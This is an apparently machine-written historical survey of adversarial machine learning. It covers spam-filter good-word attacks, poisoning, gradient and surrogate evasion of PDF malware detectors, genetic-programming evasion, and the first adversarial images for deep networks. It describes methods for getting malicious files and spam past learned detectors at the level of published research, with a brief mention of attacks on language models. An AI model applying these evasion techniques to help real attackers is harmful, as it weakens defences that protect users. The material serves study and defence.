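# AI security research from 2014 to 2018

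## How the security of learning systems was framed before deep learning

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how to attack computer systems that learn from data and how to defend them. Between 2014 and 2018 it grew from a specialty of spam and malware researchers into a large field, mainly because researchers found that the best image-recognition programs of the day mislabeled pictures after changes too small for a person to see. Much of the thinking dated from 2004 to 2013, when a small group of researchers worked out how an intelligent opponent could fool a learned filter, classified the attacks available to such an opponent, and tried several defenses.

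### Classifiers, loss and gradients

The target in nearly all of this work is a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It might label an email "spam" or "legitimate", or assign a picture of a digit to one of the classes 0 to 9. The designer picks a general form with adjustable numbers called parameters. An algorithm then sets the parameters using training data, a collection of examples labeled with the right answer, so nobody writes the classifier's rules by hand. The classifier works on a list of measurements called features. For an email, these might record which words occur in it, and for an image they are usually the brightness values of the pixels.

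Setting the parameters requires a measure of how wrong an answer is, and this measure is the loss. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, give the standard formulation. Out of a family F of candidate functions, the algorithm picks the one with the smallest total loss over the training set S:

$$f^{*}=\arg\min_{f\in F}\sum_{(x_i,y_i)\in S}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

Here x_i is an example, y_i its correct label and ℓ the loss. With the squared-error loss, an output of 0.7 when the correct label is 1 gives a loss of (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. The method relies on an assumption called stationarity, which is that future inputs will come from the same source, in the same proportions, as the training set. An opponent who chooses the inputs can violate that assumption at will.

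Training algorithms for many models use the gradient of the loss, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each parameter increases slightly. The algorithm moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The gradient can also be computed with respect to the input, with the parameters held fixed. It then gives the effect of a small change in each pixel or word, so anyone who can compute it knows which small changes raise the loss most.

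A neural network is a classifier built in layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. A deep network has many layers. The last layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

Researchers compare image classifiers on a few shared collections. MNIST has 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 pixels on a side, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images, 32 pixels on a side, in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. ImageNet has more than 14 million photographs, but most papers use the subset from its yearly competition, which has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, many as narrow as a single breed of dog. An attack or defence that works on MNIST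 may well fail on ImageNet, and this problem is central to several later disputes.

### The spammer as opponent

In 2004, researchers studying the security of learning systems mostly worked with email. Spammers had money at stake and adapted fast. Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005) describes how spammers wrote "vi@gra" once filters learned that "Viagra" mostly occurs in spam, and added words typical of legitimate mail once filters learned to recognize those.

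The most popular filter was naive Bayes. It counts how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail, treats the words as independent, and multiplies the resulting odds. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the filter is a linear classifier with one weight per word and a threshold. The weights are positive for words that are more common in spam and negative for words that are more common in legitimate mail.

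A hypothetical filter scores messages on five words and blocks any that score above 1.0. The middle column below lists its weights, and the right-hand column lists those of a second filter, with the same totals spread evenly.

| Word | Uneven weights | Even weights |
|---|---|---|
| pills | +3.1 | +2.0 |
| discount | +0.9 | +2.0 |
| thesis | −2.0 | −1.2 |
| meeting | −1.3 | −1.2 |
| lecture | −0.3 | −1.2 |

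A message with "pills" and "discount" scores 4.0 under the uneven weights, and the filter blocks it. Adding "thesis" lowers the score to 2.0, which is still too high. When the spammer also adds "meeting", the score drops to 0.7 and the message goes through with its sales pitch intact. For a linear filter, the gradient of the score with respect to the input is the list of weights, so a spammer who knows the weights can tell which words are best to add.

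*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled this contest as a game with explicit costs. The adversary earns a fixed amount for each spam message that gets through and incurs a cost for each change. It computes the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the message under the threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than the message will earn, since an advertisement that is too garbled will not sell anything. The filter responds by working backwards from each incoming message. It finds the original spam messages that the adversary's best plan would have turned into that message, and includes their probability when it estimates how likely the message is to be spam.

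Dalvi and his co-workers at the University of Washington tested an adversary-aware spam filter on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. Without an attack, an ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When the adversary could add up to 20 words to each message, the ordinary filter missed all 481, while the adversary-aware filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. The gain was smaller against an adversary that swapped words for synonyms. The ordinary filter missed 408 messages and the adversary-aware filter missed 164.

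These numbers depend on the generous assumptions that the adversary knows the filter completely, plays its best move, and does not know that the filter has changed in response. Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides play many rounds, and in the word-adding version the game never reached a stable state. Words that the adversary overused in one round stopped counting as good, so the adversary dropped them in the next, and they became good again.

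### Attackers who cannot see inside the filter

Daniel Lowd, also at the University of Washington, and Christopher Meek of Microsoft Research objected that real spammers rarely know a filter's weights. They trained two filters, one naive Bayes and one maximum entropy, on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both filters use weights and a threshold, but maximum entropy training aims directly at telling spam from legitimate mail. They counted the words an attacker would need to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

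An attacker with no access to the filter can only guess which words to add to a spam message to get it through. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so much spam already contained them. Common English words helped, but the attacker needed between about 850 and 2,100 of them. The best guesses were words frequent in ordinary English and rare in spam. With these, 112 words were enough against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy.

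An attacker who can send test messages and see whether the filter blocks them does much better. Later papers call this a black-box attack, and call an attack with full knowledge of the parameters a white-box attack. Lowd and Meek's procedure starts with one legitimate message and one spam message, and changes the legitimate one word by word until the filter blocks it. The last change gives the attacker two messages that differ by a single word, one just below the spam threshold and one just above it. The attacker then adds each word of the dictionary in turn to the message that is just above the threshold. If the filter lets the message through, the added word is a good word. With about 3,000 to 4,000 test messages, this procedure found lists from which 59 words were enough to get spam past a naive Bayes filter and 20 were enough for a maximum entropy filter. A longer search for the words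 with the most weight, using more than 60,000 test messages, reduced those numbers to 29 and 9. Sending 100,000 test messages is reasonable if it gets ten million messages past a filter, but not if the filter protects only a thousand accounts.

When nobody attacked, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, partly because it gave a few words very large weights. Those weights also made it easier to fool. On a scale where a total of −1 gets the median blocked spam past the filter, the most effective word against maximum entropy was worth −0.63, compared with −0.13 for naive Bayes. Anyone choosing by an ordinary accuracy test would therefore have picked the more vulnerable filter. These results probably understate the danger, because Lowd and Meek set both filters to block 10% of legitimate mail, and the filters they tried at 5% were more vulnerable.

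In a companion paper, *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) asked in general terms how many queries an attacker needs to reverse engineer a classifier well enough to find an input that gets past it with little modification. They gave algorithms that do this for linear classifiers. A decade later, researchers returned to the idea of learning a model by querying it and applied it to much larger targets.

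### Spreading the weight, and retraining

An obvious remedy for relying on a few heavily weighted words is to spread the weight evenly. In the table above, the even weights give the original message the same score of 4.0, but adding "thesis" and "meeting" now lowers it only to 1.6, so the spammer needs all three good words to get past the filter. Misspelling also becomes less effective. Writing "p1lls" for "pills" lowers the score to 0.9 under the uneven weights, which is enough to get through, but only to 2.0 under the even weights, so the message is still blocked. With the thousands of words in a real filter, the spammer may have to change so much that the message no longer works as an advertisement.

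Weights are usually evened out by regularisation, which adds a penalty on large parameters to the loss during training. When Lowd and Meek tried a stronger penalty on their maximum entropy filter, each attack needed 60% to 100% more words. The filter was still easier to fool than naive Bayes, and they expected an even stronger penalty to reduce accuracy when nobody was attacking. Evening out the weights ignores some of what the training data show about which words matter. In *Nightmare at test time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) called the approach too generic and instead trained classifiers to withstand the worst possible deletion of features. The intuition behind even weights held up reasonably well. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017), two researchers at the University of Cagliari, report that regularisation derived from a theory of robustness later did significantly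 better than the early rules of thumb.

Lowd and Meek found only one effective remedy, frequent retraining. Adding words from their good-word lists to spam had cut the amount blocked by 63% to 87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for maximum entropy. After retraining on spam that carried the added words, both filters blocked about as much as before the attack. But the test reused the same word lists, so it measured how well a filter recovers from an old attack, not how quickly a spammer finds new words. Lowd and Meek wrote that they assumed, and hoped, that the filter would be faster.

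Retraining also gives attackers a way to influence the system, because they supply some of the new training data. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reviewed one such experiment, in which common words in spam biased a filter towards classifying messages as spam, so it blocked more legitimate mail. The experimenters proposed ignoring common words or moving their weights towards neutral, because any attacker can guess which words are common.

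### Three axes for sorting attacks

By 2006 there were enough such cases to need classifying. Marco Barreno, Blaine Nelson and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed three questions to ask about any attack on a learning system: whether the attacker influences the training or only sends inputs to the finished classifier, what kind of harm results, and whether the attack is aimed at particular inputs or any error will do.

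On the axis of influence, Barreno's group distinguished causative attacks, which alter the training data, from exploratory attacks, which leave the learned model unchanged. The lasting terms are "poisoning" for attacks on training and "evasion" for altered inputs to a trained model. "Exploratory" is broader than "evasion" because it also covers probing a model for information.

The axis of violation began with two values, integrity and availability. An integrity attack gets harmful input accepted, while an availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes useless. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011), by Huang, Joseph and colleagues, some of them from the same Berkeley group, added privacy, for attacks that extract confidential information from the learner. The table gives an example for each combination. The four on integrity and availability follow scenarios in *The security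 of machine learning* (2010), by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, and the two on privacy follow the 2011 paper.

| Violation | Attacker influences training | Attacker only sends inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | A spammer sends harmless mail made from the words of a coming campaign, and the filter learns to accept them | A spammer rewrites or pads a message until the filter passes it |
| Availability | Attack messages full of everyday words teach the filter to block everyday mail | A spammer forges the victim's address as sender, and bounced messages and angry replies bury the victim's real mail |
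| Privacy | An attacker plants training examples that make the model reveal something about other people's examples | An attacker queries a released model to work out what was in its training data |

The harmless mail in the integrity cell can be very simple. A filter that only counts words cannot distinguish the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" from "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" If the second message arrives first and the user keeps it, the filter learns to let the pitch through. The forged-sender example fits its cell less well, because the flood of replies does not exploit anything the filter has learned. Barreno and colleagues found few attacks of that type on learning components, and suspected that there are easier ways to disrupt a service without touching its training.

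The remaining axis, specificity, runs from targeted to indiscriminate and divides every cell of the table. Two attacks on SpamBayes, a free spam filter, illustrate the two ends. In a dictionary attack, the attacker sends messages that contain a huge vocabulary, perhaps every word of the victim's language. Once the filter trains on them as spam, those words count against legitimate mail that contains them. The user, tired of losing real messages, may switch the filter off, which is what the spammer wanted. In a focused attack, the attacker guesses the words of one particular email, such as a competitor's bid, and sends spam that contains them so that the filter blocks that email. Huang and colleagues report that both attacks worked well when the attacker controlled only a small percentage of the training set.

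Defenders could also counter the dictionary attack by training the filter with and without each new message, testing both versions on mail with known labels, and discarding any message that made the results markedly worse. This method caught every dictionary message in the Berkeley tests. The filter blocked a few more legitimate messages, with its accuracy on such mail falling from 98% to 95%, but its accuracy on spam rose from 80% to 87%.

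Huang's group studied a detector that learned the normal pattern of traffic on an American research network and raised an alarm at large deviations. An attacker who plans to flood one route can first send extra junk traffic along it while the detector is learning, so that large swings there look normal. Increasing traffic by an average of 10% raised the share of floods that the detector missed from under 4% to 28%. If the attacker starts with a little junk and adds more each week, the detector keeps retraining on it, even though it discards everything it flags as abnormal. The researchers named this gradual version the Boiling Frog attack.

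How much an attack of this sort must cost is a question that Barreno and colleagues had answered for one very simple detector in 2006. Their detector draws a sphere of fixed radius around the average of its training points and flags everything outside. It retrains only on points that it has accepted. The attacker wants it to accept some point far outside, and so keeps placing new points at the edge of the sphere nearest the goal, which drags the centre that way. If the detector starts with N honest points and the attacker supplies all the later ones, then moving the centre by D radii takes at least

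$$N\,(e^{D}-1)$$

attack points. That is about 1.7 times N for one radius and 19 times N for three. The exponential looks reassuring, but the detector gets it by never forgetting anything. As Huang's paper notes, a detector that keeps all its old data also adapts less and less to honest changes in the traffic. Retraining that quickly absorbs a spammer's new vocabulary will just as quickly absorb poison, and Huang and the co-authors called secure retraining an open problem.

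### Reactive and proactive defence

Image spam shows how attackers adapt when defenders only react to them. Biggio and Roli date it to 2005, when spammers began putting their text inside attached images, where word-based filters could not read it. Spammers sent large volumes of it in 2006 and 2007. Defenders responded with fingerprints of known spam images and software that extracts text from images. Spammers then added random noise to the images, much like the distortion in CAPTCHAs, and defenders trained classifiers on the images' visual texture. Image spam has since declined, and spammers have moved on to other tricks.

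In each round of a reactive arms race, an attacker studies the system and breaks it, and the designer then studies the attack and repairs the damage. A proactive designer plays both parts before anyone deploys the system, by writing down what a plausible attacker wants, knows and can change (a threat model), simulating the attacks that follow from it, adding defences where they seem worthwhile, and repeating the process. Biggio and Roli recommend testing with increasingly strong attacks and plotting how accuracy falls, because the classifier that is most accurate without an attacker may lose its accuracy soonest under attack, as the maximum entropy filter did.

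The value of a proactive test depends on the attacker it assumes. Huang's group advised designers to assume that opponents know the learning algorithm, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography that a system's security should not depend on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. They were less sure that opponents would know the training data, which a designer may sometimes be able to protect. They also reported that, as of 2011, nobody had proposed a proven defence against evasion, in which an attacker alters the system's inputs.

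### When the field began

Researchers studying the security of learning systems were meeting regularly at workshops well before deep networks became part of the subject. NIPS, the leading machine-learning conference, hosted a workshop on learning in adversarial environments for computer security in 2007, and the journal *Machine Learning* later published a special issue on the subject. AISec, a workshop on artificial intelligence and security, held its fourth meeting in 2011 and its tenth in 2017. In 2013, the German computer-science centre at Dagstuhl hosted a workshop on machine-learning methods for computer security.

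Biggio and Roli cite these meetings to correct what they regard as the main misconception about the field, that it began in 2014. They complain that many papers on deep networks accept that date and then rediscover things already known from work on spam and malware. They date the field to 2004, with the work of Dalvi's group followed immediately by that of Lowd and Meek, whose padded spam messages they count as the first adversarial examples against linear classifiers. They also mention earlier work by Matsumoto and colleagues, who fooled fingerprint readers with fake fingers made of plastic-like material. Theoretical work goes back further. Barreno's 2006 paper credits Kearns and Li with a proof, published in 1993, that a learner trained on maliciously corrupted data can in general keep its error rate below ε only if the attacker controls less than a fraction ε/(1+ε) of the training examples,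 or about 9% for a 10% error rate.

Biggio and Roli are not neutral. They belong to the older field, and one of the works whose priority they defend is a 2013 paper by Biggio and colleagues that used gradients to fool nonlinear classifiers. But they are right on the main point. By 2006, researchers had already described attacks on trained models, attacks on the training process, attackers who learn from queries, and the need to test against an informed opponent.

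In 2014 deep networks became the target, and the audience changed too. Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that deep networks for recognising objects would misclassify images after changes that people could barely see. They were trying to understand what the networks had learned, not to break them, and looked for the smallest change to an image that would change its label. They expected to have to alter the object's shape or its background. The padding in a spam message is visible, and nobody was shocked that added words could fool a filter that counted words. It was much stranger that a network could recognise an object and then fail on what looked like the same picture. By late 2017 Biggio and Roli had counted more than 150 papers on the subject from the previous two years.

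The research question changed along with the audience. Szegedy's group asked how small a change can be and still cause an error, which measures how unstable a network is. A spammer has no reason to keep changes small and will make any that leave the message able to sell its product. Biggio and Roli therefore argue that a security test should set limits on what the attacker may alter, then let the attacker do as much harm as possible within them.

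*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a survey by Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues that covers work from 2002 onwards, finds that some recent surveys still treat 2014 as the field's starting year. It also describes attacks on large language models that plant instructions or use conversation to get around a model's safety rules. These have little in common with attacks on word weights or pixels, but the survey still distinguishes among them between attacks on training and attacks on a finished model.

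## Malicious PDF detectors and the first gradient attacks

By the early 2010s, researchers had a second test case besides spam, the malicious PDF file. A PDF is a tree of objects such as pages, fonts, images and scripts. An attacker can hide code in it that exploits a flaw in the victim's PDF reader, then send it as an ordinary attachment. A spammer can rewrite a message almost at will, but the author of a malicious PDF can only make changes that leave the hidden code working.

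### A detector that seemed hard to fool

Šrndić and Laskov (2013), in *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*, looked only at how a file is organised and ignored the code hidden in it, which attackers can disguise in many ways. Each of their detector's 6,087 features records whether the file contains a particular path through its tree of objects. In the laboratory, the detector caught 99.88% of malicious files and flagged about one harmless file in 10,000. None of the 43 antivirus engines on the scanning site VirusTotal caught as many malicious files, though the site ran them in a limited form. In a ten-week trial on new files, however, the detector caught 87% of the malicious files and the best antivirus engine caught 93%, partly because in one week the detector missed 1,842 files that all had the same structure.

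The two researchers, both at the University of Tübingen, then tried to evade their own system. They assumed an attacker who knew the model completely but could only add content, since removing parts of a malicious file might break it. A version built on a decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions, was so easy to fool that they advised against decision trees for any security purpose. They also tried two support vector machines, classifiers that place the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples of either. One was linear, like the spam filters. The other used a radial basis function (RBF), which gives a file x the score

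$$g(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i y_i\, e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2}+b$$

The x_i are stored training files, y_i is +1 for a malicious file and −1 for a harmless one, the α_i and b are learned numbers, and γ sets how fast a stored file's influence fades with distance. The detector labels a file malicious if the total is positive. When features are either present or absent, the squared distance is the number of paths on which two files differ. With γ at 0.0025, a stored file that differs in 20 paths keeps 95% of its influence, and one that differs in 400 keeps 37%. The effect of adding a path therefore depends on the rest of the file, so there is no fixed list of best additions as there is for a linear filter.

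Šrndić and Laskov used mimicry, the strongest attack they could think of. They took the harmless file that the classifier had labeled with the most confidence and copied all its features into 5,000 malicious feature vectors. The linear model's accuracy fell to about 50%. The RBF model missed 28 of the 5,000 before the attack and 30 after it. They gave the success rate as 0.025%, although two in 5,000 is 0.04%. They said they had no rigorous explanation for the RBF model's resistance, but credited its nonlinearity. They reasoned that the attacker controls the structure of the file, while the model classifies it in a transformed space that is "mathematically hard to invert".

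### Following the gradient

Within the year Šrndić and Laskov were co-authors of a paper that undercut this reasoning. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, never inverted the transformation. Their attacker only needs to know which way the score slopes at the current point, and for an RBF model the gradient is a short formula. They wrote the attack as an optimisation problem:

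$$x^{*}=\arg\min_{x}\ \hat g(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,x^{0})\le d_{\max},\quad x^{0}\le x$$

x⁰ is the original malicious file's feature vector, and ĝ is the "malicious" score as the attacker knows or estimates it. In the PDF test, each feature counts how often a keyword occurs, so the distance d is the number of keywords added and d_max is the most the attacker may add. The condition x⁰ ≤ x means no count may fall. The attacker takes a small step against the gradient, moves back into the permitted region if the step left it, and repeats until the score stops falling. The attacker lowers the score as far as d_max allows because a defender could catch a file that is barely over the boundary by moving the threshold slightly.

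Plain descent can get stuck. Far from any training data the score means little, and the path may end on a flat stretch where the file still counts as malicious. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards closeness to known harmless files:

$$\min_x\ \hat g(x)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}k\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right)$$

The sum runs over n harmless files, k is large when two files are close, h sets what counts as close, and λ sets the term's weight.

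They trained each classifier on 500 files and set it to flag 0.5% of harmless ones. Adding five to ten keywords got almost every malicious file past the linear model. Evading the RBF model took more changes, but the attack succeeded as the number allowed grew, and in some settings the extra term made it much more successful. Small neural networks resisted plain gradient descent much better than either model because their score is nearly flat far from the boundary, so descent could not start on many files. With the extra term, the attack worked on them too. Testing with plain descent alone would have made the networks look safe. Later work on defences for image classifiers repeated this error, and the underlying problem became known as gradient masking.

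The test used about 100 keyword counts rather than the Tübingen detector's thousands of paths, so it was not a direct retest of that detector. It also altered feature vectors rather than files, though Biggio and colleagues thought the additions would be easy to make in a real PDF. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, credits their paper with the first optimisation-based evasion of learning algorithms, ahead of the adversarial images that fooled deep networks. The spammer in Dalvi's 2004 work also solved an optimisation problem, but against a linear filter, whereas the newer method works on any classifier whose score has a gradient.

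### Attacking a stand-in

An attacker who lacks the real model cannot compute its gradient. Biggio and colleagues considered an attacker who instead collects files of the same kind as the defender's, labels them using the real detector, and trains a surrogate model on them. The attacker then runs the gradient attack on this surrogate, hoping that the result also fools the real detector. With 100 files, a fifth the size of the real training set, the attack was almost as successful as with full knowledge of the detector. Researchers later attacked commercial prediction services the same way, training substitute models on the services' answers.

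The attacker in this experiment still knew the features and the type of classifier. Šrndić and Laskov measured how much such knowledge matters against a detector running on the open internet in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014). Their target was PDFrate, a research service that scored each uploaded file by the share of 1,000 decision trees that voted "malicious". It used 202 features, of which its designers had described 135. Šrndić and Laskov could set 35 of those freely and increase another 33. They started from 100 malicious files in PDFrate's own training data, which made the task harder, and 97 of them initially scored 100%.

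The attacker knew only the features, the features plus either the training data or the algorithm, or all three. The mimicry attack altered each malicious file to resemble each of 30 harmless ones, then kept the version that best evaded a local model. The gradient attack used an RBF surrogate because a forest of decision trees has no usable gradient. The attacker sent only finished files to the live service, whose median score fell from almost 100% to between 28% and 42% with mimicry, and to between 29% and 34% with the gradient attack. A separate malware-analysis service confirmed that the altered files were still malicious.

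Knowing more than PDFrate's features helped attackers surprisingly little. When the attacker knew only the features, the gradient attack came within about six percentage points of the best attack with full knowledge, even though its surrogate classified only 61% of PDFrate's training files correctly.

### Evolving files that still work

Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, dropped most of the remaining assumptions. Their attacker had no gradient or surrogate model, only a rough idea of what the features might be and the detector's score for each file. It could also delete and replace parts of a file. They used genetic programming, a search modelled on natural selection. The search makes 48 randomly altered copies of a malicious file and opens each one in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, to check that it still tries to contact the same internet addresses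 as the original. It discards the copies that don't. The detector scores the rest, and the most harmless-looking ones become the starting point for the next round, for up to 20 rounds. The search also reuses changes that worked on one file when it starts on the next.

The targets were a re-implementation of PDFrate and the 2013 Tübingen detector, by then known as Hidost. Xu and colleagues used 500 malicious files that ran in the sandbox and that both detectors caught. The search got all 500 past each detector. On one desktop computer, it took an average of 16 minutes per file for PDFrate and five for Hidost. Versions evolved against Hidost also fooled PDFrate for 388 of the 500 files, while versions evolved against PDFrate fooled Hidost for two.

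The detector's designers had evaded it with only two files in 5,000 in their strongest attack, but the new attack succeeded with every file. Of the 2,859 successful versions, 761 only added content, which kept them within the limits that Šrndić and Laskov had set for their attacker. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, found that a bug in the search program had caused it to test this detector on the wrong feature vectors. When they fixed the bug and repeated the attack on 100 files, it succeeded with 84 of them. The detailed counts are therefore in some doubt, but the detector was still not secure.

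The designers of the 2013 mimicry test learned very little from it about the RBF model, which survived an attack that was not suited to it. Copying harmless features worked against the linear model, just as padding had worked against linear spam filters. Testing a model properly means building the attack around that model, as the gradient method does, or searching with few assumptions about it, as Xu and colleagues did. They warned that even a detector that resisted their search might still fall to a more sophisticated attacker.

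They traced the failures to the detectors' reliance on superficial features. People who write malicious PDFs seldom include the incidental content found in ordinary documents, so its absence was a strong sign of malice in the training data, even though it has nothing to do with what makes a file dangerous.

### Feature vectors and real files

Any set of pixel values within the allowed range is a valid image, but a malware detector computes its features from a file. An attacker who has found a promising feature vector must still build a file that has those features and runs, and there may be no such file. Features also depend on one another, since adding content makes a file larger and shifts the relative positions of its parts. In one of the attacks on PDFrate, the gradient method produced a feature vector with a file size of −426,760 bytes. The file that Šrndić and Laskov built from it had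 26,782 bytes and matched the other values only roughly. Such approximate files still lowered the detector's scores.

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) calls these unplanned changes side-effect features. It also says that in a real attack, the attacker must be able to make the changes, the program must keep its function, the changes must survive any preprocessing by the defender, and the result must look plausible. Few researchers had worked under these conditions. The paper counts roughly 40 papers on malware among more than 1,600 on adversarial machine learning from the previous six years, and many of those 40 worked only in the feature space.

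Tests on feature vectors can overstate or understate how easy a detector is to evade. PDFrate's designers had tried an attack that gave the most important features random values typical of harmless files, and it was extremely effective on feature vectors. When Šrndić and Laskov built real files the same way, the attack hardly worked, because changing one feature disturbed others. Assuming that attackers can only add content, on the other hand, made detectors look safer than they were. The size of a change is also a poor measure of how difficult it is for an attacker, since, as Tong and colleagues point out, a large change in the features may leave a program's behaviour intact and a tiny one may stop it working.

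### Defences and their price

PDFrate's designers had proposed a kind of vaccination, in which the defender alters some malicious training files as an attacker would and then trains the detector on the result. In the 2014 test, this worked when the attack exactly matched the one the defender expected, but accuracy fell below 10% against a different attack.

The evolutionary search depends on the detector's score, and Xu and colleagues thought that hiding the score might make their approach infeasible. A year later, in *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark*, Dang and colleagues (2017) got every test file past both PDFrate and Hidost using only the detector's verdicts.

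Tong and colleagues compared several forms of retraining. In each, they ran an attack, added the successful evasions to the training data, retrained, and repeated. One version used the evolutionary search, and another changed feature vectors directly. A third also changed feature vectors but held "conserved" features fixed. An attacker cannot change any of these features individually without breaking the malicious function. They found eight among the 2013 detector's roughly 6,000 features. The table shows the share of 100 malicious files for which the evolutionary search failed after retraining.

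| Training | 2013 detector | Later version of Hidost |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16% | 2% |
| Retrained on the evolutionary search | 96% | 98% |
| Retrained on altered feature vectors | 62% | 70% |
| The same, with conserved features fixed | 87% | 100% |

Tong and colleagues then tested the detectors against a different attack, MalGAN, which uses a neural network to choose features to add. In most cases the detectors retrained on the evolutionary search, which had done well against that search, stopped none of the MalGAN attacks, while those retrained with conserved features stopped all of them. Retraining on feature vectors also made detectors miss more ordinary malware when they were set to raise very few false alarms, as a mail scanner must be. Fixing the conserved features reduced that loss but did not always remove it.

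Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, report that earlier attempts to retrain detectors on attacks had raised the share of harmless files flagged to as much as 85% for one PDF detector and 67% for an Android one. They sought guarantees instead, such as that no insertion into any one branch of the document tree can change a "malicious" verdict to "harmless". Their method computes an upper bound on the model's error across all permitted changes and trains the model to lower it. Averaged over three such guarantees, the model provably kept its "malicious" verdict for 92.27% of malicious test files. It flagged 0.56% of harmless files, compared with under 0.1% for the best ordinary detectors. Attackers who ignored the permitted limits could still evade the model, but the evolutionary search needed up to 21 times as many changes to a file.

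A decade after the first gradient attacks, researchers still disagreed about how much the difficulty of translating altered features into a real file protects a detector. *PAD* (2023) reports preliminary experiments on Android features in which the side effects of this translation did little to weaken attacks, so a rough translation may be good enough for an attacker. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) treats the translation as a serious obstacle for any method that computes its changes in feature space, and favours altering programs directly to generate attacks.

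## Adversarial images for deep networks

In December 2013, a few months after the gradient attacks on PDF detectors, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported a similar attack on photographs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They found it while studying what deep networks learn. Researchers usually interpreted a network by taking one unit, which is one of the numbers a layer computes, and looking for what the images that gave it the highest values had in common. Szegedy's group found that random combinations of units produced equally coherent sets of images, so single units seemed to have no special meaning.

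This kind of inspection covers only ordinary images. The group also wanted to know how a network behaves when an image is changed very slightly. Researchers generally assumed that the network would give the altered image the same label as the original, because a tiny change to a picture does not change what it shows.

### The smallest change that alters a label

To test the assumption, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would give an image a wrong label chosen in advance. Let x be the image, written as a list of m pixel values between 0 and 1, f(x) the network's label for it, l the wrong label, and r the change. The problem is then

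$$\min_r\ \lVert r\rVert_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

The last condition keeps the result a valid image. The condition on the label is awkward because a label jumps from one class to another and gives no hint of which way to move. The group therefore replaced it with the network's loss for the label l, which falls smoothly as the network comes closer to giving that label:

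$$\min_r\ c\,|r|+\mathrm{loss}_f(x+r,\,l)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

The number c controls how heavily changes to the image are penalized. If c is too high, the best solution barely changes the image and the label stays the same. If it is too low, the change is larger than it needs to be. The group searched for a value of c that balanced the two, solving the problem for each value with L-BFGS, a standard method that uses recent gradients to estimate how a function curves. For a deep network the solution is only approximate, so a smaller change may also work.

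The group's search succeeded for every image on every network they tried, including AlexNet, which had won the ImageNet competition in 2012. On AlexNet, the average distortion across 64 images, measured as the root-mean-square change per pixel, was 0.0065, or less than two steps on a 256-step brightness scale. The group printed a few randomly chosen examples beside the originals. The pairs looked the same, but AlexNet labelled all the altered versions as ostriches.

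Small adversarial changes caused more errors than much larger random noise. When the group added random noise to handwritten digits with a standard deviation of 1, equal to the whole range from black to white, people could hardly read them, but a network still classified 51% correctly. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

### Examples that fool other networks

The group had expected the smallest change to depend on chance details of training, such as a network's random starting values. They tested this by training three networks on MNIST digits. Networks A and B learned from the same 30,000 images but had layers of different sizes, while network C had the same layers as A and learned from the other 30,000. The table shows how often changes made for one network caused errors in another, both at their original size of about 0.06 and after the group enlarged them to 0.1.

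| Changes made for | Tested on | Error at original size | Error when enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 26.2% | 98% |
| A | C | 5.9% | 43% |
| B | A | 6.25% | 96% |
| B | C | 5.1% | 22% |
| C | A | 8.2% | 27% |
| C | B | 8.2% | 50% |
| Random noise | A, B or C | 2.2–2.6% | 2.6–2.8% |

Transferability is the tendency of an adversarial example to fool models other than its target. At their original size, the changes to the images transferred only weakly, since all three networks already misclassified about 2% of unaltered test images. Enlarged changes transferred much better, especially between networks trained on the same data.

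A comparison of six models produced some even weaker results. Changes made for a network with two hidden layers of 100 units caused errors on 6.6% of images in a larger network of the same kind and on 2% in a model built on an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. A heavily regularised linear classifier got 21.1% of the altered images wrong, but it also got 21.2% of the unaltered images wrong. Changes made for that linear classifier transferred best, causing errors on 34% to 76% of images in the other five models, but they were also the largest, at 0.14.

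Szegedy's group tentatively suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" too improbable to appear in a test set but scattered so densely that there is one near every image. They compared these pockets to the rational numbers, which are infinitely rare among the real numbers but lie arbitrarily close to each of them. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, later illustrated the comparison with a classifier that labels a number by its sign but reverses the label if the number is rational. It is right about essentially every number drawn at random, but each has a misclassified number arbitrarily close to it. Tanay and Griffin point out that this does not explain why training would produce such a strange rule.

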